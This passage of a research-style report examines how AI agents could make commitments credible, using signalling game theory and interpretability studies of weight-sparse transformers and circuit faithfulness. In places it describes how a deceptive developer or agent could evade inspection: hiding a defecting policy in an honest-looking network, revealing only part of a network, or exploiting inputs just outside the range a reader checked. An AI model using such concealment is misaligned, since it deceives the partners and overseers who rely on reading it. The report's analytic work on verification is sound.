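When becoming readable takes too few points to deter defectors, an agent's choice to do so reveals nothing about its type, but inspecting its network still does. Suppose that half of all agents are cooperators, *k* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.75. Both types become readable. Out of 100 agents, 50 cooperators and on average 12.5 defectors pass the inspection, so an agent that passes has an 80 percent chance of being a cooperator. That is more than enough for a reader facing the ordinary payoffs, but a reader who would lose 10 points if betrayed needs about 85 percent.

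The model treats each agent's type as fixed, but a developer who has not yet trained the agent can choose its type. Making the agent readable reduces the developer's payoff by *k* whether the agent cooperates or defects, so *k* does not affect that choice. Cooperation then gives at least as high a payoff as defection once *q* reaches 0.5, the same threshold as in the calculation for program games.

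*Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that a player who moves first loses the advantage of commitment if the other player observes its move with even slight noise. If the second player is already certain what the first will do, it will dismiss any surprising observation as an error, and the first player is then free to do something else. The partner's commitment to act on what it reads also protects against this problem, because the partner must respond even to a reading it didn't expect.

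### Costs that fall on the wrong side

In Spence's model, a degree works as a signal because it costs more for the applicants employers want to avoid. Readability would work the same way if it reduced defectors' payoffs more than cooperators'. With *q* at 0, the reduction would have to be at most 2 for cooperators and more than 4 for defectors. With *q* at 0.6, the limit for cooperators would still be 2, but a reduction of more than 1.6 would be enough for defectors.

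Readability might be a greater burden for defectors than for honest developers if hiding a cheating policy inside a network that looks honest takes extra work. But it can also be a smaller one. Suppose using a readable network lowers a developer's payoff by 0.1 points a day. An honest developer who runs it for ten days loses 1 point, while a defector who swaps it for a dense network after the first day loses 0.1.

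A penalty that falls only on defectors avoids this problem. Suppose a defector that escapes detection expects to lose a further *P* points when others discover what it did. It now stays unreadable if *k* exceeds (1 − *q*)(4 − *P*). With *k* at 1, an expected penalty above 3 separates the types even if the partner learns nothing from reading the network. A tied-hands signal can therefore be credible when a sunk-cost signal is not. Publishing the weights can help impose such a penalty, because outsiders can rerun the network on the same inputs and check whether its actions match the agent's, but someone must still be able and willing to punish the defector.

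Signaling good intentions is often costly even for honest agents. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) compares how states signal that their goals are compatible with another state's (reassurance) and that they are willing to fight over something (resolve). A credible signal has to be costly to a dishonest sender, though not necessarily to an honest one. States that are willing to fight can often show it with signals that cost them nothing. The most prominent signals of reassurance, however, are usually costly even for states with benign intentions, because cooperating leaves them more vulnerable. Benign states therefore hesitate to send these signals, which makes it easier for hostile states to blend in with them.

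Yoder adds two difficulties. A state that is gaining power may cooperate only because others can still constrain it, so its behaviour today is weak evidence of what it will do later. It is also hard to tell which interests lie behind a cooperative act, and a hostile state can pass off cooperation on a minor matter as goodwill on a major one. Both difficulties apply to AI agents. A reader may learn how an agent behaves while it still depends on its partners, but not how it will behave once it becomes more capable. The reader may also learn how it behaves in one kind of deal, but not in the kind that matters. Yoder's argument is conceptual. He doesn't measure how often reassurance fails or claim that it is impossible.

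### Promises when the stakes are very large

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the case where these difficulties are worst: how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained AI that made doing so easy. Rivals who don't believe the promise might start a war to stop it from getting such AI.

Patell and Guest identify a power shift problem and a type shift problem. The power shift problem is that a cost which looks large today may be trivial beside what a country could gain once it dominates. A sunk cost is of little use because an aggressive state also wants to avoid a preventive war, and gains more from avoiding it, so it will accept the cost, wait, and attack later. Installment costs fail for the same reason, and so no cost works in the model above when *q* is 0. Even with some ability to read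 the network, larger stakes make a fixed cost less useful. If all the payoffs in the model were ten times larger and *k* were still 1, *q* would have to exceed 0.975 instead of 0.75.

The power shift problem also applies to tied hands, since the penalty must exceed what even a very aggressive state would expect to gain by breaking its commitment. Patell and Guest doubt that reputational damage would be enough, because voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries can punish a state only if it still needs them. They see more potential in reducible costs, such as assets held in escrow that the country forfeits if it breaks its word, but the amount might have to be enormous.

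The type shift problem is that intentions change, because officials come and go and power may change the people who hold it. A neural network has an advantage over a government here, since its policy stays the same as long as its weights do, although its memory or instructions can still alter its behavior. But Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo some common kinds of training that make it refuse requests. A rival would therefore need to know that nobody had modified the model since the inspection.

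The strongest option they consider is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes breaking the promise impossible. A state could build AI systems that lack the dangerous capabilities or that reliably refuse to use them. A readable network could help verify the refusal. Rivals would also need to be sure that the state had no powerful AI systems they didn't know about, and reading the known ones can't establish that. The guarantee would also have to cover technologies the AI helped invent and later AI systems it helped build.

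Patell and Guest conclude that no single measure is likely to be enough, but several together might be. They think the task is easier if rivals are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, or whether the United States would want to use it against them, since a rival who already doubts the danger needs less evidence.

### What a refusal to be readable reveals

A developer who can show that its agent is trustworthy has a reason to show it, so readers may be suspicious of one who doesn't. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this argument in 1981. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, describe the setting as one where a sender may be vague but can't lie.

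Suppose that agents differ in reliability, the percentage chance that they will keep a promise, and that their values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A partner gives each agent business in proportion to how reliable it thinks the agent is. If no agent disclosed its reliability, the partner would assume 50 for each, so every agent above 50 would gain by disclosing. The partner would then assume an average of 25 for those that stayed silent, so every agent above 25 would disclose too, and so on down to the bottom. Economists call this unravelling. Once it is complete, staying silent is as bad for an agent as proving that it is completely unreliable.

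Disclosure costs stop unravelling early. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) lists them among the known reasons unravelling fails, citing Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). In the example, suppose disclosure costs 10 points. An agent with a reliability of 20 gets 20 − 10 = 10 if it discloses. It also gets 10 if it stays silent, because that is the average for agents between 0 and 20. All agents below 20 therefore stay silent. A cost of 25 keeps the bottom half silent, and at 50 or more nobody discloses, so silence reveals nothing.

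Training a network to be readable makes it less capable, and the larger the loss, the less suspicious a reader should be of a developer who refuses. The same holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma model. Suppose half of all agents are cooperators, 40 percent of the cooperators would lose more than 2 points by becoming readable, and all defectors stay unreadable. Out of 100 agents, 50 defectors and 20 cooperators remain unreadable, so cooperators make up about 29 percent of that group. If every cooperator would lose less than 2 points, none of the unreadable agents would be cooperators.

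Unravelling also depends on the partner's options. It works in the example because a slightly better reputation always brings slightly more business. Titova and Zhang point out that if the partner can only say yes or no, better agents may not mind being grouped with worse ones. A reader in the Prisoner's Dilemma has only two moves. If it cooperates whenever it estimates reliability at a third or more, it will trust all the silent agents, who average 50%, so nobody needs to disclose.

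Suppose the reader accepts agents whose expected reliability is at least 85 percent. An agent could choose to prove only that its reliability is at least 70 percent. The agents able to prove this average 85 percent, so the reader accepts them all, including those at 70, because the more reliable agents raise the average. A developer could get this result by making only part of a network readable. To prevent it, the reader would have to insist on seeing more and assume that any agent showing less has the lowest reliability consistent with what it shows.

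Silence also reveals less if the sender might be unable to disclose. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) traces this point to a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye. For neural networks, it may be the most important reason not to read too much into a refusal, since a developer may refuse only because nobody knows how to make a network of that size readable. As the methods improve and spread, a refusal will reveal more.

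Developers also decide what to find out about their own networks. Escudé studied a sender who can secretly choose which information to gather, at no cost, before reporting to a receiver. If the sender can prove something better than the receiver's starting belief, it reveals everything it has learned, because the receiver assumes the worst about anything withheld. The sender can still influence the receiver by choosing not to learn certain things. Similarly, a developer might run only the inspections that are likely to turn out well.

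Escudé found that the receiver does best when the sender can prove that the state is certainly good but cannot prove any weaker claim. The sender then has a reason to learn the full truth and reveal it. This suggests that people inspecting a network should give little credit to partial tests that look encouraging. However, the model assumes that learning takes no effort or resources, and fully understanding a large network may take a lot of both or be impossible.

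### What a readable agent exposes

Trustworthy agents may also refuse to be read because it would reveal their weaknesses. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries that are close to war over territory. The first proposes a division, and the second can accept or fight. The first doesn't know whether the second is strong, and if it thinks strength is unlikely, it offers too little and a strong opponent fights. Inspectors could verify the second country's strength, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point.

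The first country would gain from a surprise attack on the right place but lose more from an attack on the wrong one, so it won't attack if it has only an even chance of choosing correctly. If it would gain 2 or lose 3, for example, it would lose 0.5 on average by guessing. After an inspection it would know where to attack. The second country therefore refuses to let the inspectors in, and the two go to war even though they could have avoided it with the right information. An agent is in a similar position to the second country if its weights reveal its lowest acceptable price or inputs that make it malfunction.

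*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies senders who prefer to keep the other side uncertain, for instance because the other side would use what it learned to leave them with as little as possible. In some equilibria, a sender who can disclose evidence ends up worse off than one who cannot. An agent can therefore be hurt just by being able to make itself readable, since others may expect it to disclose and hold its silence against it. CSET also warns that using transparency as a signal can conflict with the need for privacy and security.

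DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each player submits a device that reveals the player's private information only to players whose devices would do the same and follow an agreed plan. If a player submits a different device, the others withhold their information from that player and punish it. In the war example, the second country would reveal its strength and weak point only to an opponent already committed to a fair division and to not attacking. They proved that such devices can support any achievable outcome that leaves each player, given what it knows about itself, at least as well off as if the others punished it. That includes any such outcome that can't be improved for one player without hurting another.

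To show how this might work in software, they extended Oesterheld's program, which usually simulates its opponent and sometimes cooperates unconditionally. Their version cooperates by revealing its information and following the plan. A cheat can gain a little here too. If the largest payoff in the game is 5 and the probability of unconditional cooperation at each step is 1 percent, the average gain from cheating is at most about 0.1 by their formula.

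Sharing a neural network's code may immediately reveal the private information that the device was supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a modular architecture, in which the agent could show the part that contains its strategy and hide the part that contains its private information. This would work only if the hidden part couldn't override the strategy, and the reader would still have to verify that it couldn't.

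Another proposal is for each agent to put a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies can inspect each other's complete code but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only agreed information to the original agents, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send anything more. The agents then learn the result without seeing each other's weights or needing a mediator. DiGiovanni and Clifton caution that commitments may be implicit in the complex weights of neural networks, and that independently trained agents may not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

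Showing only part of a policy also creates a danger for the reader. Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, showed how a player can steer a cautious opponent with selective but truthful statements about its own future moves. In their simplest example, player A chooses left or right, and player B then chooses one of two outcomes. Left gives A either 0 or 2, and right gives A either 1 or 3. A expects the worst in each case, so it goes right. B then picks the outcome best for itself, which gives A 3 and B 2.

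Now suppose B truthfully commits to choosing the outcome that gives A 2 if A goes left. Going left then guarantees A 2, while going right guarantees only 1, so A goes left. Because A believed B's truthful commitment, A ends up with 2 instead of 3, and B gets 3 instead of 2.

Artemov and Prud'homme proved that if each player makes *n* choices between two options, B needs at most *n* such commitments to bring about any outcome this method can reach. With ten choices each, a game has more than a million possible endings, and ten commitments are enough. The result depends on A always preparing for the worst, and a reader who considered why B revealed those particular moves might do better. Still, the result is a reason for readers to choose for themselves which situations to examine.

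### Redesign for trade, and the difference between promises and threats

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives a reason to expect that some agents would choose readability anyway. The post suggests that the first very capable AI systems may be hard for others to understand because they will come from large-scale training instead of deliberate design. They might even be worse at establishing trust than humans, who share an evolutionary history and are adapted to living together. But an agent might redesign itself or its successors to be more transparent if it expected this to bring more gains from trade or some other competitive advantage. On this view, commitments would start weak and become stronger as agents rebuilt themselves.

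In the Prisoner's Dilemma model, an agent earns 2 more points from a deal with a partner that trusts it than from a deal without trust, so ten deals with trust would make up for losing 20 points on a redesign. An agent could therefore redesign itself for profit without having good intentions, and the redesign alone would not prove that it was trustworthy. Its partners would have to rely on what they could read in the new design. According to the post, simple and elegant designs won't necessarily be easier to interpret, since the same basic principles could be implemented in many ways.

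The post also argues that promises to cooperate should be easier to verify than threats, because checking another agent's intentions takes work that the reader must be willing to do. Someone who hopes to gain from a deal has a reason to do it, whereas the target of a threat can decline to look. The post compares this to kidnapping, where no lawyer would draw up an enforceable contract binding the kidnapper to kill the hostages. The exceptions are simple automatic mechanisms that anyone can understand from outside, such as a system that launches missiles when its sensors detect an attack. These suit destructive threats but are too crude to express a complicated trade agreement.

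Yoder argues the opposite for states, holding that reassurance is harder to signal than a willingness to fight. The disagreement may arise because the two sources consider different kinds of signal. A state can show resolve through visible actions that need no effort from its rival, much like the automatic mechanisms that the post treats as an exception. The post's main argument concerns promises that the other side has to inspect closely.

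The post's argument also depends on reading taking enough effort that a target can credibly refuse to do it. In the left-or-right game described earlier, reading took no effort, and the threat could succeed. Methods that make networks easier to read would make promises easier to check, but also make it harder for a target to avoid learning about a threat.

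## Experiments with weight-sparse transformers

Weight sparsity is a training method that forces most of a network's weights to be exactly zero. Researchers have measured how much performance a network loses when it is made readable this way, and how much a reader can then see. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A zero weight passes nothing from one unit to the next on any input, so a reader can rule out most connections without running the network.

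### Training with most weights at zero

The networks follow the design of GPT-2, mostly with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, called channels. Training works as usual, with an optimizer adjusting the weights to reduce errors, except that after each adjustment the training program keeps only the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix held the weights 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.05 and could keep only two, it would become 0.9, −0.4, 0 and 0. The optimizer also updates the zeroed weights, so a connection can come back if a later update makes its weight large enough.

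The network starts out dense, and the limit on nonzero weights tightens steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80 percent for the largest and sparsest models. Gao and colleagues found that this gradual schedule helped substantially. The training procedure leaves each neuron at least four nonzero weights, because neurons with fewer tend to go dead. It also zeroes all but the largest quarter of the activations at several points in the network.

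A neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few channels, which discourages the network from spreading one concept across many units. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes the method as a straightforward way to be sure that features have few connections and don't interfere with each other. Developers can also widen the network by adding neurons and channels while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same.

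### Finding the circuits

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a string or a set, because Python has different syntax for adding to each.

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. They described this circuit as a set of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. A neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

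Their pruning algorithm gives every node an on/off switch and adjusts the switches to minimize the sum of the network's error on the task and the number of nodes left on. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training data, a technique called mean ablation. The node then no longer responds to the input. The switches stay the same for every prompt, so one circuit has to handle the whole task.

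The standard target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by the number of edges and took the geometric mean across the 20 tasks, which keeps one very large circuit from dominating the average.

### Smaller circuits, and what they cost in accuracy

Gao and colleagues mainly compared a sparse network with a dense one that predicted Python code about equally well. The sparse network's circuits were about 16 times smaller at every level of task error the researchers allowed.

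They also tested whether each circuit was both sufficient and necessary for its task. Keeping a circuit and freezing everything else preserved performance, so the circuit was sufficient. Freezing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so it was also necessary. A reader of commitments needs both results. If a circuit is sufficient but not necessary, the network may have a second mechanism for the same job that might act differently when the commitment matters.

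Gao and colleagues measured capability by the error in predicting code. When they set more weights to zero in a network of fixed size, the circuits shrank but the predictions got worse. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gave both smaller circuits and better predictions, since the wider network could do everything the narrower one could and had more places to put its connections. Training for longer improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

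### How a sparse network closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It depends on an attention head, which computes a key and a value at each position in the text, and a query at the position where the network is about to predict. The head compares the query with all the keys and outputs an average of the values, weighted towards the positions whose keys match best. The circuit works as follows:

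1. The opening quotation mark enters the network, and two neurons in the first layer respond to it. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value.
3. The query at the last position is a positive constant, so the head always looks for an opening quote. It skips the text in between and copies the type to the end of the string.
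4. A positive value makes the network predict a double quote, and a negative value a single one.

Gao and colleagues checked the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value across all the training data. This raised the network's error less than a fifth as much as removing the query did.

The two neurons, the key channel and the value channel have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A person could go through all 41 to see what else feeds into these parts and what else they affect. This would not show that every influence on the choice of quotation mark had been found, since other parts of the network could still affect it without passing through these ones. Some of the nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data.

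### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

The circuit for closing lists gives the best evidence that people can predict how a sparse network will behave on new inputs by reading it. A Python list ends with a closing square bracket, and a list inside another list may end with two together. The network has to predict whether one or two come next.

Gao and colleagues found that a weight-sparse transformer detects opening brackets and then uses an attention head to average the detector's output over all the preceding text. It treats this average as the depth of nesting. A second attention head produces two closing brackets only if the average is above a threshold.

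An average is an unreliable way to count brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens (the word-pieces the network reads) averages 0.1, and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the network gets both right. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1 and the network closes only one bracket. If a comment before a flat list contains a stray opening bracket, the average rises to 0.17 (two brackets in 12 tokens) and the network closes one too many.

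The real network made both mistakes. Gao and colleagues fooled it with a stray bracket in a comment, and the unpruned network also failed on long nested lists. The size of the second effect matched the activation of the channel that stores the average. Dense networks with similar capability made the same mistake on long lists.

If a developer promised that this network would close every list correctly, tests on short lists would support the promise, but a reader who knew the network's method would know to try long ones. The explanation identified two weaknesses but didn't rule out others, so it falls far short of listing every input on which the network fails.

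The work took about one researcher-day for each of three circuits, which Gao and colleagues chose because they looked simple. The third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a string or a set. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program sets the variable's type, and a second head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The table shows how closely the interpreted parts are connected to the rest of the network.

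| Task | Parts interpreted | Their connections to the rest of the network | Could someone trace it without examples of the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 | Probably |
| Closing nested lists | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for related parts left out | Probably not |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 | Possibly not |

The answers in the last column are Gao and colleagues' own judgments. For most of these circuits, the researchers needed to know which behaviour they were looking for before they could find the circuit. This matters for reading commitments because a reader often won't have examples of the situation that matters most, such as a chance to betray a partner for an unusually large reward.

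### Whether the circuit is what the network really uses

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness and compare it with causal scrubbing, a stricter test with two requirements. If two activations of a node mean the same thing under an explanation, swapping them shouldn't affect performance. If a node is irrelevant under the explanation, replacing its activation with any value it takes on the training data shouldn't affect performance either. Their circuits met the first requirement only on some tasks, and early trials suggested that the second was much harder to pass than mean ablation. They argue that freezing nodes at their averages is still unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because unnatural activations should harm performance far more often than help it.

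*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that. Drori trained two-layer sparse and dense networks on simple stories and repeated the pruning on three language tasks. On two tasks the sparse networks had smaller circuits, as Gao and colleagues had found. On the third, only two of the three sparse networks had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

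Drori then changed one task so that its answers made no sense. The correct next word was "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The network is very unlikely to have learned the nonsense rule, so pruning probably built the behaviour out of parts that normally do something else. In other circuits, Drori found nodes whose meaning differed between the pruned and complete networks. One attention head focused on the person's name in the complete network, but spread its attention evenly after pruning.

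Another experiment shows how this could mislead someone reading a network's commitments. The prompts had the form "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". Drori pruned the network using only prompts with one male and one female name. A circuit can get all of these right either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The two rules disagree when both names have the same gender.

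The complete network was right on 89 percent of prompts when the genders differed and 81 percent when they matched, so it must have relied on the first name. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target error. Many of the resulting circuits relied on the second name and got almost every prompt wrong when the genders matched. A reader using one of these circuits would have predicted the opposite of what the network did on prompts only slightly different from those used to find the circuit.

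Part of the problem comes from normalization, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. Switching nodes off shrinks the total, and normalization then scales up the remaining nodes, giving them more influence. When Drori held the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. The change improved predictions on new prompts in one network and worsened them in another.

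These results don't apply directly to the OpenAI circuits, because Drori set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, and later thought that averages might have been more faithful, although the circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. Drori blames the pruning algorithm for the results and says they have little bearing on whether sparse training is a good idea.

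The evidence that the OpenAI circuits are necessary is also stronger than the evidence that they are sufficient. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that testing sufficiency means altering everything outside a small circuit, which pushes the network far from its normal operation. Testing necessity means removing only the small circuit, which is a much milder change.

A high average score can also hide failures in the cases a reader cares about. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) describes a circuit that scored 0.956 on a common measure of faithfulness, where 1 is a perfect match, but reproduced only 15.2 percent of the network's mistakes. If the network's job were to keep a promise, its mistakes would be the times it broke that promise. The bracket-counting circuit did much better on mistakes, since it showed where the network would go wrong.

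One commenter on Drori's post proposed a tougher test. The researcher picks the nodes that make up the circuit, and an adversary then tries to make it fail by choosing which other nodes to switch off. A circuit that passes doesn't depend on a convenient choice of what to remove. The commenter had used this kind of test in related work and warned that without limits, the adversary can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. The test suits readers of commitments well, since they also want to know whether anything outside the circuit can change the outcome.

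Having few nonzero weights doesn't guarantee small circuits. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70 or 90 percent of the weights from trained image classifiers, then retrained them to recover some of the lost accuracy. Zhang then extracted the circuits behind 100 kinds of image. To avoid several of the flaws Drori had found, Zhang required the circuits to match the network's own decisions, including its errors, limited the effect of normalization, and compared only circuits that reproduced their networks equally well.

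Circuits in the dense network used 15 percent of its 74,160 nodes on average. In the main comparison, the sparse networks' circuits were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger. They contained far fewer weights, but only because the sparse networks had fewer weights everywhere. Gao and colleagues imposed sparsity during training and counted edges instead of nodes, so Zhang's result doesn't contradict theirs. Drori suggested rechecking Gao and colleagues' main comparison with a more faithful way of extracting circuits. Until someone does, the sixteenfold figure may partly reflect the pruning method.

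### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe when each weight matters across all the network's input, without choosing a task first. They set a weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the network's predictions changed most. They then showed those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions meant to identify such places, for example by checking whether the current word was "import" or "from".

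To score a function, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function predicted it mattered, and measured how much of the lost performance came back. They also did the reverse, restoring the weight only where the function predicted it didn't matter. Suppose removing a weight raises the network's error by 10 units. If restoring it in the predicted places reduces the error by 9, and restoring it everywhere else reduces it by 1, the function scores 0.9. A function failed if it scored below 0.75 or picked out more than half of all positions, since a description that applies almost everywhere explains little.

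Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero weights from four networks. They tested each function on the text that had inspired it, on a sample of new text, and on ten further samples, where it had to pass reliably:

| Network | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse network | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse network | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense network | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
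| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense network | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The strictest test widened the gap between sparse and dense networks, because most of the dense networks' apparent successes depended on the researchers' choice of text. In the sparse networks, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on predictions passed. The percentages varied by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the functions, but the four networks ranked in the same order with all four language models the researchers tried.

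Even in the best network, 85 percent of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their figures as a lower bound on how many weights can be described, because most of the functions used only one or two neighbouring words and could not express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The researchers left open whether the descriptions would hold for text unlike the training data, which someone reading a network's commitments would need to know.

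### The cost of sparse networks

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense networks of similar capability. Much of this gap comes from the hardware. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. On one common chip, the H100, the circuits for block multiplication can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but believe that networks of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones.

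If a dense agent uses one cent of computation to negotiate a deal, a sparse agent of the same ability would use between $1 and $10. That would rule out the sparse agent for a purchase worth 50 cents but hardly matter for a contract worth a million dollars. But in large deals the extra cost would also do little to deter a cheat, so the reader would have to rely on inspecting the network.

More money alone would not produce a large sparse network that people can read. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping their networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues think their method cannot feasibly produce fully interpretable frontier networks. They hope instead to reach about the ability of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2020.

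In the harder tasks, the circuits still spread concepts over several nodes, and those nodes also did other jobs, although much less than in dense networks. Some nodes also carry information in how strongly they are active, as well as in whether they are active. An explanation of the bracket-counting circuit, for example, has to cover the exact values of its depth channel. Gao and colleagues suspect that weight sparsity may need to be combined with other constraints, such as letting only a few expert modules work on each input.

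A related method limits activations instead of weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained language models in which only a few neurons in each feed-forward block could be active at once, and found that most neurons came to have a single clear meaning. Moderately widening the network made up for the accuracy lost to extreme sparsity. Sparse activations limit how many neurons a reader must consider on a given input, but each neuron can still have many connections to others.

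### Sparse explanations of dense networks

Because dense networks need so much less compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse network to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse network alongside a set of bridges that translate between the two networks' activations at each layer. An encoder turns the dense network's activations into the sparse network's, and a decoder does the reverse. The training aims to make the two networks interchangeable, so that a computation can start in one, cross a bridge and finish in the other with an output close to what the dense network would have produced.

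Gao and colleagues first tested the idea on a small four-layer dense network, bridged to a sparse one of the same depth. They found a channel in the sparse network that recorded the type of quotation mark. They gave the networks a string that opened with a double quote, and changed the channel's activation to what it would have been for a single quote. When they used a bridge to translate this change into the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. For a second test, they bridged another sparse network to the same dense one and changed a channel that tracks whether a line of Python should end in a colon. The dense network's prediction moved in the expected direction, but less sharply. The researchers call these results preliminary.

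*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix from an existing dense network as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so there is no need to train a second network. The factorization inserts a layer of intermediate units between the matrix's inputs and outputs, and each unit connects to only a few of them. Researchers can then switch the units on and off to look for circuits.

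Yan and colleagues first replaced one matrix at a time, in GPT-2 Small and in several of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion weights. Their circuits needed fewer connections than circuits from competing methods that reproduced the original equally well, and their method used less than 1 percent as much data. Two exact factorizations with dense factors needed more connections, so the advantage came from sparsity and not just from splitting the matrix in two.

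They also replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small. Small errors built up from layer to layer, and the prediction error rose to 3.90. Adjusting the nonzero weights, without adding any, lowered it to 3.44. A network trained to be sparse from the start, with the same 26.8 million nonzero weights, had an error of 3.45 and needed 2.9 billion tokens of text, compared with about 21 million for the decomposition.

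In Yan and colleagues' tests, removing the circuits found in the network trained to be sparse had almost no effect on two of the four tasks, while removing those found in the decomposed network impaired it on all four. This comparison is weak evidence about the OpenAI networks, because both networks compared were only about 68 percent sparse. Yan and colleagues also relied mainly on mean ablation, and they warn against assuming that each intermediate unit is independent or has a single meaning.

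If the committer keeps running the original dense network, the decomposed version only approximates it, and a reader can't be sure that the difference is harmless. The committer could avoid this by running the decomposed network itself. The reader would then be inspecting the weights that determine the decisions, but tens of millions of them would be nonzero, which is still far too many to check by hand.

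### From quotation marks to goals

Closing a string is a much simpler task than deciding whether to keep a promise. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised this in an AI Alignment Forum comment on Gao's announcement of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). He asked how the method could scale, since the circuits for an agent's main goals and principles would presumably "involve a lot more than just two neurons and two attention channels".

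Gao and colleagues expect that, even under optimistic assumptions, complex behaviour in more capable networks would involve extremely large and complicated circuits, which people might need automated tools to understand. They also say that capable networks may do some things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the project "a very ambitious bet".

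To get useful results sooner, they propose explaining only part of what a frontier network does. Researchers could train a bridged sparse network on a narrow but important range of inputs, such as those involving deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. They suggest this could support safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use.

The idea suits commitments, which also cover only certain situations. But the sparse network would match the dense one only as far as its training had made them agree. Drori's pronoun experiment shows how an explanation can fit one set of inputs and fail on closely related ones. A developer who wanted to cheat could look for inputs just outside the range the reader had checked.

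A developer could do without a stand-in by letting a small sparse network make the decision. If the decision is simple, the network might be small enough to read and practical to run, even if it needs 100 times as much compute as a dense one. The reader would still have to verify that the rest of the agent can't override the decision or distort the information it depends on.

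## Experiments with modular networks

If a module, a small group of units with few connections to the rest of the agent, determines whether the agent cooperates or defects, a reader needs to inspect only that module and its connections. In a dense network, even a small group has many outside connections. Suppose two neighbouring layers have 10,000 units each, and the group includes 100 units in each layer. Then 10,000 weights connect units within the group, and 1.98 million connect them to units outside it. Developers therefore have to train the network so that the group has few outside connections, or so that its function depends little on them.

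Structural measures of modularity count the connections between modules or add up their weights. Ablation tests switch a module off to see which abilities disappear. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) warns that structural modularity differs importantly from what engineers mean by functional modularity. Someone relying on a commitment needs functional modularity, and also needs to know how much of the module's function the rest of the network has also learned, which is called leakage.

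### Penalizing connections between modules

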